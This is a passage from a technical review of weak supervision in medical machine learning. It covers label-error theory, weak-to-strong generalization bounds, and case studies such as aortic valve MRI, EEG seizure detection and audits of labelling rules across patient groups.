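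The overall error rate is a poor guide to the size of the zero-signal region. In one set of photographs labelled by crowd workers, 40.21% of the labels were wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimated that at most 4% of the images fell in that region. A simple classifier trained on those labels, using features from a pretrained model, was 95.71% accurate. Errors do far more harm when they are concentrated. In an example from Diochnos, an adversary can make a model fail on a share ε of cases by flipping just over half of the labels in a chosen region, which is only slightly more than ε/2 of all the labels. Among the 100 atypical patients, 51 wrong labels would be enough. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) compared random and systematic label errors on a set of photographs in 100 classes. At a high rate of corruption, accuracy was 61.65% with random errors and 33.39%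 with systematic ones.

Errors from default negatives fall between the two cases, because they are always missed disease. Suppose the functions find a random share c of diseased patients. A model trained on these labels then estimates a patient's probability of disease as cp instead of the true value p. With c = 0.82, patients whose true probability is between 0.5 and 0.61 drop below a threshold of 0.5. The order of the patients stays the same, so lowering the threshold to 0.41 restores the original decisions. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), which studies diagnosis codes as incomplete labels, points out that this correction fails when c depends on the patient's features. If c is 0.9 for typical patients and 0.1 for atypical ones, an atypical patient with a 95% chance of disease gets a score of 0.095 and a typical patient with a 20% chance gets 0.18, so any single threshold that flags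 the atypical patient also flags the typical one.

Methods for learning from incomplete diagnoses have often assumed that the recorded cases are a random sample of all cases. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that real data often violate this assumption, and instead estimates each case's chance of being recorded. For a patient group that the labelling functions almost never match, that chance is close to zero, and there would be few recorded cases to estimate it from.

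### Expansion: correction through neighbouring cases

A labelling function gives the same report the same vote every time, so its errors are not random in the way the flipping models assume. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) starts from this point and argues that earlier theory could not explain why end models often do better than the labels they were trained on. For a simple two-word rule, the error bound of Fu and colleagues becomes 4α(1 − α) on the covered cases, where α is the rule's error rate, and 100% on the uncovered ones. With 10% errors and 80% coverage, the bound would allow an overall error of 49%, barely better than guessing.

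Lang and colleagues name two effects that such a bound leaves out. In pseudolabel correction, the end model is right on cases where its training labels were wrong. In coverage expansion, it performs well on cases that no labelling function labelled.

Their assumption that the input determines the errors fits a model that reads the same text as the labelling functions. It fits cross-modal projects less well, because there the model gets only the image. Errors that result from a radiologist's choice of words look random to the model if the wording is unrelated to what is visible in the image (low separability), but not if it follows from a visible form of the disease (high separability).

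The theory considers one true class at a time, such as all patients who have the disease. It divides the class into S_good (cases with correct training labels), S_bad (cases with wrong ones) and T (cases with none). S combines S_good and S_bad, and α is the share of S with wrong labels, which must be below one half. Each case x has a set of neighbours, N(x), which might be paraphrases of a text or images that lie close together in an embedding space. A model is robust at x if it gives x and all its neighbours the same label.

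Expansion describes how well two sets are connected through their neighbours. A set B expands to a set A, with constants c and q, if every part U of B that makes up more than a share q of B satisfies

P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B).

With c = 0.8, for example, any half of B must have neighbours that make up more than 40% of A. The theorems require this only of sets U formed by the mistakes or correct answers of models that the training could produce.

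When a wrongly labelled patient has many correctly labelled neighbours, a robust model can match the wrong label or the neighbours' labels, but not both. Matching the neighbours usually fits the training data better, so ordinary training favours the correct answer.

The pseudolabel correction theorem turns this into a bound. Let f be the model, y the true label and ỹ the training label. If S_good expands to S_bad and the model fits the training labels reasonably well,

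err(f, y | S) ≤ err(f, ỹ | S) + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × P(f not robust | S).

Without any assumption about neighbours, the best available bound is err(f, ỹ | S) + α, since the model can be wrong wherever its prediction differs from the label and wherever the label is wrong. Expansion reduces the second term. A model that is robust and correct for everyone differs from the labels exactly where they are wrong, so err(f, ỹ | S) = α and the bound is α(2 − 3c/2). This is lower than the labels' own error rate only if c is greater than 2/3.

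For the uncovered cases, the coverage expansion theorem gives

err(f, y | T) ≤ max(q, [err(f, ỹ | S) − cα] / [c(1 − 2α)]) + [1 + α/(1 − 2α)] × P(f not robust | T).

Here T must expand to S_good, so that uncovered cases have enough correctly labelled neighbours. T must also expand to S_bad, which makes the pattern of connections regular enough for a tight bound. The bound has the constant c in its denominator, so it quickly becomes useless as the connections become sparser.

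Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. Their rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurred more often, and abstained otherwise. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings of the reviews, used paraphrases as neighbours and estimated c separately for each class. The table gives the highest errors from five training runs, with bounds from a slightly tighter version of the theorems.

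| Reviews | Estimated c (S_good to S_bad) | Rule's error on covered reviews | Model's error on covered reviews (bound) | Model's error on uncovered reviews (bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 0.11 | 0.04 (0.05) | 0.16 (0.37) |
| Positive | 0.497 | 0.33 | 0.35 (0.37) | 0.29 (0.33) |

The model corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, where the rule had been wrong three times as often. The theory predicted which class would improve. Coverage expansion occurred in both classes, since the error rates on uncovered reviews were well below the 50% expected from guessing. However, the test covered only two classes and one rule, and the values of c are the lowest that a random search found, so the true values could be lower.

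The choice of end model also matters. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then reproduce every label, mistakes included, and have no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed small neural networks with plentiful data and found that label correction appears early in training and that training for too long can undo it. A model might also learn the signs shared by both forms of a disease before it learns to tell them apart, but their analysis does not deal with patient groups.

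### A slice with few correctly labelled neighbours

The expansion bounds apply to a whole class, so a model can satisfy them while missing everyone in a slice. In the opening example with default negatives, all 1,000 diseased patients have a label and α is 0.18. Suppose two patients are neighbours exactly when both are typical or both are atypical. S_bad contains 90 typical and 90 atypical patients. The 810 correctly labelled typical patients make up almost all of S_good, but only half of the patients in S_bad are their neighbours, so c is about 0.5.

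The model that flags only typical patients disagrees with 10% of the labels, and the bound on its true error is 0.10 + 0.18 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.145. The theorem therefore guarantees that the model is more accurate than its labels, which were wrong for 18% of patients. Its true error is 10%, but the patients it gets wrong are the entire atypical group.

Lang and colleagues allow a developer to apply the theorem to a smaller group instead of a whole class, provided all its members have the same true label. This doesn't help the atypical patients, because the functions mislabel 90% of them and the theorem requires an error rate below one half. Most neighbours of a mislabelled atypical patient are also mislabelled, so the mechanism that corrects isolated errors reinforces the wrong label instead.

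If the pipeline drops unmatched patients, the problem appears in the second bound instead. T then consists of 90 typical and 90 atypical patients. The only labelled neighbours of the atypical half are the ten atypical patients whom the functions found, who make up 1.2% of the 820 labelled patients. This makes c about 0.024. A model that ignores those ten disagrees with only 1.2% of its training labels, and with no wrong labels the bound becomes roughly 0.012/0.024, or 50%. The model in fact misses all 90 atypical patients in T, which is half of T. If it also fitted the ten labels and was robust, it would find the other 90, so correcting the gap depends on just ten patients.

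A slice needs patients like those ten to connect it to the correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes expansion to such overlap points, which contain both a pattern that the weak labeller can use and a harder one that only the stronger model can learn. An example is a patient whose report includes a familiar phrase but whose scan shows the atypical form.

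The guarantee also doesn't cover small groups, because expansion only has to hold for sets larger than the constant q, and the second bound never falls below q. If a developer sets q at 5%, the guarantee provides no information about a slice that makes up 3% of the class, however strong expansion is elsewhere.

Measuring expansion in a real dataset could in principle reveal weakly connected slices, but it requires knowing which training labels are wrong, and Lang and colleagues used the true labels for this. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) also tried the measurement on medical images. It computed the correction bound for a model that outlines cell nuclei in brain tissue and obtained 0.32, while the observed error was 0.17. That is an average over nuclei, so it could hide a badly outlined type of cell, just as the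 14.5% above hides the atypical patients.

### Labels from a model trained on a different mix of patients

The labeller can itself be a trained model, such as one that a hospital fits to a few hundred gold labels and then runs over a large archive. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) asked what happens when a minority group's share differs between the two datasets. They call the labeller the teacher and the end model the student. The minority's share is η_ℓ in the teacher's gold-labelled data, η_u in the archive and η_t among the patients used to test both models.

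They solved this exactly for a form of linear regression. The result is simplest when teacher and student represent group membership in unrelated ways and the archive is very large. Apart from a common factor, the errors are then

teacher: p + (η_t − η_ℓ)² D

student: 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² D.

D measures how far apart the two groups lie in the teacher's features, and p, which is at least 2, grows with the number of features the teacher uses to represent the group. The student always beats the teacher when the archive has the same mix as the gold-labelled data, because the second term of the student's error is then zero. Its advantage shrinks with the square of any difference between the two mixes. For example, if the minority share is 40% in the gold-labelled data, 10% in the archive and 50% in the test data, the teacher's error is p + 0.01D and the student's is 1 + 0.09D. The student is then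 worse than the teacher when D exceeds 12.5(p − 1), however large the archive is.

Balancing the archive can therefore reduce how much a student improves on its teacher. Liu and colleagues tested pairs of image models on four sets of photographs with minority cases, such as waterbirds that appear against land rather than water. When the teacher had learned from data with few or no minority cases, students improved on it most if the archive was just as unbalanced. The improvement shrank as the minority's share of the archive rose to one half. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, raising that share helped. A hospital that adds scans from an under-represented group to its archive may therefore gain little if the labeller was trained on few or no cases from that group.

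Their remedy doesn't require knowing which cases belong to the minority. After the first round of training, they train the student again on only the cases where it is most confident, using the loss (1 − p_ỹ^k)/k, where p_ỹ is the student's probability for the training label and k is a constant between 0 and 1. This loss gives less weight than the usual logarithmic loss to labels to which the student assigns a low probability. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 combinations of models and settings, and the mean relative gain ranged from 4.32% to 11.73% across the four datasets. For the worst-served group, which they could define in three of the datasets, the mean relative gain ranged from 3.81% to 21.14%.

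This would probably not repair the gap in the opening example. A student that can tell the two forms apart gives typical patients a score of 0.9 and atypical ones 0.1, so it is equally confident about both groups, and selecting confident cases would keep the wrong labels. The new loss would also reduce the influence of the few correct positive labels on atypical patients. With k = 0.7, such a label, to which the student gives a probability of 0.1, has about a fifth of the weight it would have under the logarithmic loss. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the selection step removed a larger share of minority cases than of others when the archive was balanced and the teacher's data were not. That raises accuracy when the minority's labels are poor, but it also leaves the student with fewer minority cases to learn from.

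The theory also assumes that both models could represent the right answer, and that the teacher errs only because its gold-labelled data are few and noisy. A labelling function with no pattern for atypical disease errs instead because it cannot recognise those cases. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) separates these two kinds of error, also for linear regression. In that setting, a student can filter out much of the random variation in its teacher's labels, but whatever the teacher is structurally unable to represent limits how well the student can perform.

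### Telling correction from copying without gold labels

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a geometric account of when a student model copies its labellers' errors and when it corrects them. For a linear student trained with squared loss, they split each labeller's error into a part the student can reproduce, which it inherits, and a part it can't, which it filters out. In one of their examples, the labellers have an average squared error of 5 in two settings, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the largest errors. The accuracy of a set of labelling functions therefore doesn't determine the end model's accuracy. The atypical patients are a simple case of this. The functions make the same errors on them whichever end model a developer chooses, but only a model that can represent the difference between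 the two forms will inherit those errors.

Unlabelled data can't show which of these has happened. Li and Cai construct two settings with identical inputs, labellers and trained students. The first labeller's student has a squared error 3 units lower than the labeller's in one setting and 1 unit higher in the other. Any procedure for telling the settings apart without gold labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. However, gold labels have to supply few unknown quantities, at most m − 1 for choosing how to weight m labellers, no matter how complex the student's representation is.

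In the opening example, a developer could see that the model gives low scores to 100 recognisable patients and that the functions voted "positive" for ten of them. The data would look the same if all 100 were healthy and those ten votes were false alarms. A clinician could tell the two cases apart by examining a few dozen of the patients' scans.

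## Published clinical projects and what they measured by patient group

Few published projects include a clinician's review of the model's errors, and most compare the end model with gold labels across all patients together. One exception is a heart project that other researchers have since cited as an example of a labelling gap. A series of studies on epileptic seizures comes closer to measuring such a gap.

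### Five rules for a malformed heart valve

The aortic valve normally has three flaps. Between 0.5% and 2% of people have only two, a malformation that can damage the heart and may require surgery. *Weakly supervised classification of aortic valve malformations using unlabeled cardiac MRI sequences* (Fries, Varma and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained to recognise it in short MRI films of blood flowing through the aorta. UK Biobank, a British health study of about 500,000 volunteers, had released these films for 14,328 people. The films came without reports describing the valve, so the labelling functions had to work from the images.

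Software cropped each film to the aorta, found the frame with the strongest flow and separated the bright blood from the dark background, which left a silhouette. Blood passing through a normal valve makes a roughly circular silhouette, while a two-leaflet valve produces an ellipse or a lopsided triangle. Each of the five functions set thresholds on one measurement of the silhouette: its area, its perimeter, its brightness, its eccentricity (0 for a circle, rising towards 1 as an ellipse gets longer) or the ratio of its area to its squared perimeter. This ratio is about 0.080 for a circle and lower for any other shape, for example about 0.067 for an ellipse twice as long as it is wide.

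The table gives the functions' results on single frames of test data. The last two columns count only frames on which the function voted.

| Measurement | Coverage | Conflict | Correct on malformed valves | Correct on normal valves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 22.6% | 11.5% | 76.5% | 62.9% |
| Perimeter | 9.8% | 8.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Eccentricity | 87.4% | 38.9% | 85.7% | 42.3% |
| Brightness | 28.9% | 24.1% | 0.0% | 69.0% |
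| Area/perimeter² | 90.4% | 41.7% | 67.5% | 49.6% |

The two functions with the highest coverage were wrong on more than half of the normal frames they voted on. No function had a precision above 25%, so at least three quarters of each function's "malformed" votes were false alarms.

The eccentricity function must have voted on every malformed frame, because it found 85.7% of them with abstentions counted as misses, and its accuracy on the malformed frames it voted on was also 85.7%. Abstention was therefore not the main problem for malformed valves. These figures need some caution because they don't match the paper's patient count. The published rates fit 42 malformed frames out of about 540, or seven patients at six frames each, but the paper counts three patients with the malformation in its test set.

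The label model estimated the functions' accuracies from their votes and allowed for some dependence between the functions. Software inferred the dependencies from the functions' code by checking which measurements they shared. It can detect that the ratio depends on the area and the perimeter. But all five measurements come from the same silhouette, so turbulent blood flow that distorts its outline could cause several functions to vote wrongly at once.

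The pipeline labelled 4,239 patients, 264 as "malformed" and 3,975 as "normal". Fries and colleagues trained the end model on equal numbers of each, so in a training set of 4,000 films each "malformed" film appeared seven or eight times on average. The model's F1 score was 61.4 out of 100, compared with 37.8 for the same type of model trained on 106 films that a cardiologist had labelled by hand. Most of the gain came from precision, which rose from 30.7% to 70.0%, while the share of malformed valves found rose only from 53.3% to 60.0%.

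### Where the valve labels could have a gap

The label model gave each patient six probabilities of a malformation, one for each frame around the peak of blood flow. The pipeline labelled a patient positive if these averaged more than 0.9 and negative if any fell below 0.5. The 304 patients out of 4,543 who met neither condition got no label and were dropped, so they are the first place to look for missed groups.

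For each of the 304 patients this rule dropped, all six frames leaned towards "malformed" or were evenly balanced, but the average was too low for a positive label. They outnumber the 264 patients who received one. Many were probably normal, because the functions often gave false positives, but some could have had mildly malformed valves. The paper gives no gold labels for them. The rule could also give a negative label to a patient whose malformed valve looked round in one frame, for example if five frames had probabilities of 0.9 and one had 0.4.

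The functions' thresholds may also cause a gap. Fries and colleagues set them by hand using a development set of 100 normal and six malformed valves. They found candidates for this set by searching for diagnosis codes that suggested the malformation, and a cardiologist checked the scans. The six patients may therefore have had more obvious disease than people whose malformation no doctor had noticed. They describe the condition as underdiagnosed in medical records, and thresholds based on diagnosed patients may be too strict for undiagnosed ones.

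Heart size depends strongly on sex, so Fries and colleagues scaled the measurements by separate averages for men and women. Otherwise, a single threshold on area would have meant something different for each sex. They did not make a similar adjustment for height or age, and their main results do not give separate accuracies for men and women.

The test set was too small to reveal any of these gaps. It contained 90 patients chosen at random, three of whom had a malformed valve. The published scores are averages over five training runs, so a sensitivity of 60.0% means nine detections out of 15, and the hand-labelled model's 53.3% means eight. The published confidence intervals cover only the variation between training runs and leave out the uncertainty from having just three positive patients. The gold labels were also uncertain, because they were the majority vote of three cardiologists whose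 agreement beyond chance was only 0.354, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### What the false alarms had in common

Fries and colleagues then ran the model on 9,230 new patients. It flagged 570, or 6.2%, about three times the highest usual estimate of the malformation's prevalence. One of the cardiologists reviewed 100 of the flagged films and found 28 two-leaflet valves, 47 valves with some other disease and 25 cases explained only by turbulent flow or a fault in the image. The most common other disease was aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve, which the cardiologist recorded in 37 patients.

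Of the 72 false alarms, 47 were patients with another valve disease. The reviewer had divided the 100 films into four equal groups by the model's confidence and found between six and nine true cases in each, from which the paper concludes that the errors were randomly distributed. They were spread evenly across confidence levels, so a higher threshold would not have removed many of them. But they were almost certainly not random with respect to disease, because far fewer than half of ordinary volunteers have a diseased valve.

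The labelling functions are a plausible cause. A narrowed valve (stenosis) can make the stream of blood irregular, and the functions count an irregular silhouette as a sign of a malformed valve with two leaflets. If they voted "malformed" for most patients with stenosis, those patients would form a noisy-label slice, and the end model would have learned the mistake from its labels.

The errors may have another explanation. Fries and colleagues point out that even clinicians find it hard to distinguish these diseases from this view of the valve alone, so a model trained on correct labels might confuse them too. The paper doesn't report how the five functions voted on the 47 patients, and the cardiologist did not review the hand-labelled model's false alarms in the same way. The review identified a group of patients on whom the model often fails, but not the cause.

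The project's other check does not help separate these explanations. Over a median of 19 years, flagged patients had 1.8 times the risk of a major heart problem or stroke (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.4). Fries and colleagues take this as evidence that the model detects something medically relevant. But patients with stenosis also have a raised risk, so a model that flagged them by mistake could produce the same result.

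Eyuboglu and colleagues included the project in a survey of 13 reported model failures, as the only example of a noisy-label slice. They wrote that its labelling functions "may systematically miss coherent slices", but neither paper tested this hypothesis on the valve data. Jared Dunnmon and Christopher Ré co-wrote both papers, so the hypothesis comes partly from people who knew the project well and is not independent evidence.

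The review of 100 films found false alarms, but the hypothesis also concerns patients whom the functions missed. The only published check of the model's negative predictions covered 18 patients, and one of those predictions was wrong. With so few patients, the true error rate could be from about 0.1% to 27%.

The number of flagged patients roughly indicates how many cases the model could have missed. If 28% of the 570 had two-leaflet valves, that would be about 160 people, or 1.7% of the 9,230. At 2%, the usual upper estimate of prevalence, there would be about 185, so the model could have missed around 25. Those could still be most of the patients with one mild form of the malformation. The 28% is uncertain, because the same cardiologist judged 11 of 18 flagged patients in a separate sample to be true cases.

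### Projects that labelled reports and notes

Several other Stanford projects used labelling functions for text, including the X-ray, CT and EEG study by Dunnmon and colleagues and the hip implant study by Callahan and colleagues. In *Multi-task weak supervision enables anatomically-resolved abnormality detection*, Eyuboglu, Angus and colleagues (2021) trained a model to find abnormal uptake of a radioactive sugar in scans used mainly for cancer. In *Scalable Approach to Consumer Wearable Postmarket Surveillance*, Yoo, Viggiano and colleagues (2024) searched clinical notes for patients whose smartwatch or similar device had warned them of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

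| Task | Labelling functions | Gold test set | Overall result | Breakdown in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-ray (Dunnmon and colleagues) | 20 | 533 images | No significant difference from full hand labelling | None |
| Abnormal knee X-ray (same study) | 18 | 356 examinations | Several points better than full hand labelling | None |
| Bleeding on head CT (same study) | 7 | 170 scans, about 20 with bleeding | No significant difference from full hand labelling | None |
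| Seizure onset in children's EEG (same study) | 11 | 250 seizure clips, a fifth of the set | No significant difference from a tenth of the hand labels | None |
| Hip implant complications (Callahan and colleagues) | 42 | 633 notes | F1 of 70.2, against 45.6 for a majority vote of the functions | Type of complication |
| Abnormal uptake on PET/CT (Eyuboglu and colleagues) | Rules to find 94 body regions, plus a language model | 814 examinations | Area under the ROC curve above 75% in 22 of 26 regions | Body region |
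| Heart alerts from wearables (Yoo and colleagues) | 8 | 600 notes, 105 positive | F1 of 83 | None for accuracy |

None of the main results break down coverage or error by age, sex, race or scanner. Two projects break down their accuracy in another way, and both found large differences. In the hip implant study, the end model's F1 score was 16.6% to 486.2% higher than the rules' score for most types of complication. The rules found very few cases of particle disease, a reaction to debris from a worn implant, and the model found many more. But the rules scored 12.6% better on abnormalities described from X-rays. The overall F1 of 70.2 therefore combines large gains on some complications with a loss on another.

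In the PET/CT study, some regions rarely had abnormalities. Only 68 training examinations had abnormal lymph nodes around the coeliac artery, and a model trained for that region alone did no better than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve of 50.2%. A model first trained jointly on 26 regions where abnormalities were more common reached 78.0%. This approach can help with rare abnormalities, but it depends on the few available labels being mostly right.

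Gold labels can also miss the same abnormalities as the training labels. Radiologists labelled the PET/CT test set from the written reports, so any abnormality the report left out counted as absent in both training and testing. In one case, the model flagged mild uptake in a lymph node in the groin. The reporting doctor had considered it harmless and not mentioned it, so the flag counted as a false alarm, although Eyuboglu and colleagues thought the uptake at least deserved a second look.

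The way that study combined several mentions of the same region could also produce more false positive labels for patients with long reports, perhaps because they have had many earlier scans. It assumed the mentions were independent and calculated the probability of an abnormality as 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the language model's probability for mention i. A region with three mentions that are each probably harmless, at 0.2, would get a probability of 0.49. A region with no mentions gets a probability of 0, so it is labelled negative by default.

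Yoo and colleagues chose the test notes for the wearables study in a way that could have hidden missed cases. They included a note only if a word such as "notify", "detect" or "show" appeared within 30 characters of the device's name. This gave them more relevant notes to label, but it excluded notes that described alerts in other ways, which the labelling functions would also be more likely to miss. They also used the test set to choose the label model and the best version of the end model, so the F1 of 83 is probably somewhat too high.

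This matters because the study then compared patient groups. Among patients whose notes mentioned a wearable, its published counts imply that the end model found alerts for 12.5% of White patients and 5.3% of Hispanic patients, and for 15.2% of men and 7.3% of women. Some of these differences are probably real. Yoo and colleagues note that in the Apple Heart Study, a trial with 419,297 participants, people who received alerts also tended to be older, male and White. But if doctors described alerts differently across groups, or recorded them less often for some, the model's errors would also affect the comparison. Hispanic patients made up 4.2% of those with a detected alert. At that rate, the test set's 105 positive notes would include only four or five from Hispanic patients, too few to check the model's accuracy for them.

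The hip implant study has a similar problem. Callahan and colleagues compared complication risk between implants, adjusting for age, race, sex and other illnesses. They did not report whether the model detected complications equally well for each implant. If surgeons used more standard wording for one brand, its complications would be easier to find and that brand would appear more dangerous.

These projects date from 2019 to 2024. Newer language models, such as the one Yamagishi used in 2026, would probably read the reports better, but that would not recover findings a doctor left out or provide gold labels for small patient groups.

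### Seizure detection from technicians' notes

An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and an expert may need to read hours of it to find a seizure. For the EEG project in the table, Dunnmon and colleagues took their labels from written reports, which refer to a whole recording and do not give the time of each seizure. To find suitable clips, they used a small network tuned to make no false detections on development data, and at that setting it detected only 15% of seizures. The training set therefore probably contained mostly obvious seizures, and subtle types may have been rare. The seizures that the network missed were not mislabelled as negative, because the negative clips came from other recordings.

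The comparison model also learned without expert labels, from technicians' notes of possible seizures. In *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography*, Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) checked such notes against an expert's reading of 112 recordings from the same hospitals. Only 37% of the marked seizures were real, and the notes included 45% of the real ones. Technicians mark anything suspicious so that a doctor can check it, and they may mark only some of the seizures when a recording has many.

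The 2020 study nevertheless trained useful models directly on these notes, one for children and one for adults. With 60-second clips, the area under the ROC curve was 93% for children and 94% for adults. With 12-second clips, it was 91% and 82%, respectively. A group can therefore appear well or badly served depending on how much of the recording the model receives.

In *Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes*, Saab, Tang and colleagues (2024) then trained a single model for both age groups on 68,920 hours of EEG from 12,297 patients. Their labelling functions searched the notes for words such as "seizure", "sz" and "spasm". A 60-second clip counted as positive if a note marked the start of a seizure in it, and as negative otherwise, so seizures that the technicians missed were labelled negative by default. Two experts labelled a separate set of 37,588 clips, including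 1,244 with seizures, from which the researchers drew their test set.

The model scored 85.6%, compared with 73.3% for one trained on 16,058 expert-labelled clips. The researchers compared its performance across patient groups and seizure types. They suspected that it did badly on some groups because training had put every other abnormality in the same "no seizure" class as normal brain activity. To test this, they trained a second model on the same clips to recognise seizures and 25 other events in the notes, such as movement, slow waves and isolated spikes. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for seizure onset, from the preprint by Saab, Tang and colleagues (2023).

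| Group | Trained on seizures only | Trained on 26 events |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 85.6% | 91.5% |
| Adults | 89.4% | 92.7% |
| Adults in intensive care | 88.5% | 94.0% |
| Children | 82.9% | 91.2% |
| Focal spike-and-wave seizures | 84.3% | 92.0% |
| Seizures with evolving rhythmic slowing | 89.8% | 93.2% |
| Generalised spike-and-wave seizures | 85.5% | 90.0% |

The difference between adults and children fell from 6.5 points to 1.5. Both models had the same seizure labels, including the same mistakes, so those labels alone cannot explain the original difference. The second model may have learned features of children's EEG that it could not learn from the seizure labels alone. It also produced about half as many false alarms per 24 hours when the researchers set both models to find the same share of seizures. The improvements for the last two seizure types in the table were not statistically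 significant.

It is unclear whether the original difference between adults and children came from a labelling gap. The 2020 study checked the technicians' notes but did not report separate error rates for the two groups. Its separate models for children and adults performed almost equally well on 60-second clips, which suggests that children's recordings are not much harder to classify or label. This evidence is weak because the two studies used different models and test clips.

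There is better evidence that the model reproduced the technicians' false alarms. For clips without a seizure, the first model's false positive rate was 8% overall, but 27% for clips that technicians had wrongly marked as seizures. These patients were not in the training data, so the model could not have memorised the notes about them. Saab and colleagues attribute the higher rate to training on technicians' labels. That is probably part of the reason, but these clips also looked enough like seizures to mislead a trained technician, so a model trained on perfect labels might also misclassify more of them. The study does not report the false positive rate on these clips for the model trained on expert labels.

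### How many gold labels a group comparison needs

Suppose a model detects 80% of diseased patients overall but only 50% in one group. To have about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, a developer would need gold labels for about 20 diseased patients from that group, even if the 80% were known exactly. The valve project's test set had three diseased patients in total. In the wearables study, a random sample would have needed nearly 500 positive notes to include 20 from Hispanic patients. The seizure study's expert-labelled data included seizures from 395 patients, which was enough to compare large groups such as children and adults.

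A developer can reduce the cost by choosing extra patients from a group that might be missed, but must first know which group to check. Reviewing a model's errors, as the cardiologist did for the valve project, can suggest one. Reviewing only positive predictions will not reveal missed patients, and a random sample of negative predictions will contain few of them if the disease is rare. If there were 25 malformed valves among the 8,660 patients whom the valve model classified as normal, a reviewer would have to examine about 350 films on average to find one.

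These projects all come from one research community, and all but the valve study used data from Stanford's hospitals. A labelling function that fails on another hospital's wording would still look accurate in their tests. Failed projects are also less likely to be published, so a set of successful ones cannot show how common labelling gaps are.

Even a reliable difference between groups does not show that the labelling functions caused it. To test that, researchers need the functions' votes on the affected patients and, for comparison, a good model trained on gold labels. If that model fails on the same group, the functions are probably not the main cause. Most projects lack such a model because they turned to labelling functions when gold labels were scarce. In the valve project, the hand-labelled training set contained only six malformed valves. Dunnmon and colleagues had a radiologist's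 label for each of their 50,000 chest X-rays, so they could have compared the two kinds of training for each patient group, but their main results give only the overall comparison.

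## Audits of labelling rules and language-model labellers across patient groups

Few published projects tested their labelling functions separately on different patient groups. Audits do this by comparing an existing rule's output with gold labels, or with a substitute for them, before anyone trains a model on that output. The most consistent difference they have found is by age. Programs that label chest X-ray reports are less reliable for the oldest patients. Differences by sex and race vary with the details of the rule, such as whether it requires a hospital stay.

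### Why a rule can work for one group and fail for another

Many rules rely on a disease's typical symptoms, which can differ between groups. Women having a heart attack are less likely than men to complain of chest pain and more likely to complain of other kinds of pain. Sun, Bhave and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Phenotype Definitions for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a rule built around chest pain may find too few women.

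Doctors may also describe the same finding in different words. *Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?* (Hegde, Ninan and colleagues, 2025) studied 95,008 children's chest X-ray reports. It started from CheXpert's list of keywords and had to add phrases and abbreviations used in the children's reports. *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* combined CheXpert's program with a tool for detecting negation, and two radiologists checked the results on 1,000 Brazilian reports. The program found 97.7% of the mentions of fluid around the lungs but recognised only 20% of the uncertain mentions as uncertain. The 20% figure could rest on as few as ten mentions.

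A rule can only find what someone has recorded, so it misses more patients in groups that have fewer visits or tests. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of autism in California, where diagnoses among Hispanic children fell after federal policies required hospitals to verify citizenship. Rules that require proof of treatment also miss more patients in groups that are treated less often. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that doctors in US veterans' hospitals prescribed statins and other heart drugs less often to Black patients than to white ones, so a rule for high cholesterol that requires such a prescription would miss a larger share of Black patients than of white ones.

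Hospitals write diagnosis codes mainly for billing, which gives them reasons to record some conditions and leave out others. Rao, Shoaibi and colleagues (2025), in *CohortDiagnostics*, cite an estimate that codes in claims to Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, identified 64.2% of people with Alzheimer's disease. Only 58.3% of the people with an Alzheimer's code had the disease.

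Codes can also differ from what a doctor writes about the same admission. In Murin's study of discharge summaries, the language-model functions for heart failure voted positive on 96% of the admissions that had a heart failure code, but only 29% of the admissions with a positive vote had the code. For fractures the figures were 9% and 89%. The language model therefore flagged about three times as many heart failure admissions as the codes did, but only about a tenth as many fracture admissions. Murin attributes this to codes listing whatever matters for billing, whereas the model picks out what the summary emphasises. Patients at two hospitals with different coding habits would have different chances of a positive label.

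Finally, a labeller may treat missing documentation as a negative result. One of Murin's prompts told the model to quote evidence for each answer, and another was a questionnaire. Where the model classed a patient's mental status as "not documented" under the first prompt, it often answered "intact" under the questionnaire. The questionnaire could therefore give a false negative label to a confused patient whose memory nobody had assessed.

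### Social needs: comparing records with patients' own answers

Most audits take their gold labels from medical records, so they can't detect a problem that the records leave out. Vest, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of 4 Methods to Assess Health-Related Social Needs*, avoided this by using patients' own survey answers as the reference standard. Between January 2022 and June 2023, research staff recruited 1,252 adults at primary care visits in two Indianapolis health systems. They completed five published questionnaires, one each for food insecurity, unstable housing, financial strain, transport barriers and legal problems such as a history of imprisonment.

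The researchers compared these answers with the participants' records from the previous 12 months. One method searched clinical notes for keywords. A second applied expert-written rules that combined the keyword results with other data, such as diagnoses and address history. A third was a machine learning model trained on the record data and neighbourhood statistics, with the survey answers as labels. The table gives each method's sensitivity and then its specificity (the share of people without the need whom it leaves unflagged).

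| Need | Participants with the need | Keyword search | Rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food insecurity | 43.1% | 0.07 / 0.99 | 0.16 / 0.96 | 0.76 / 0.65 |
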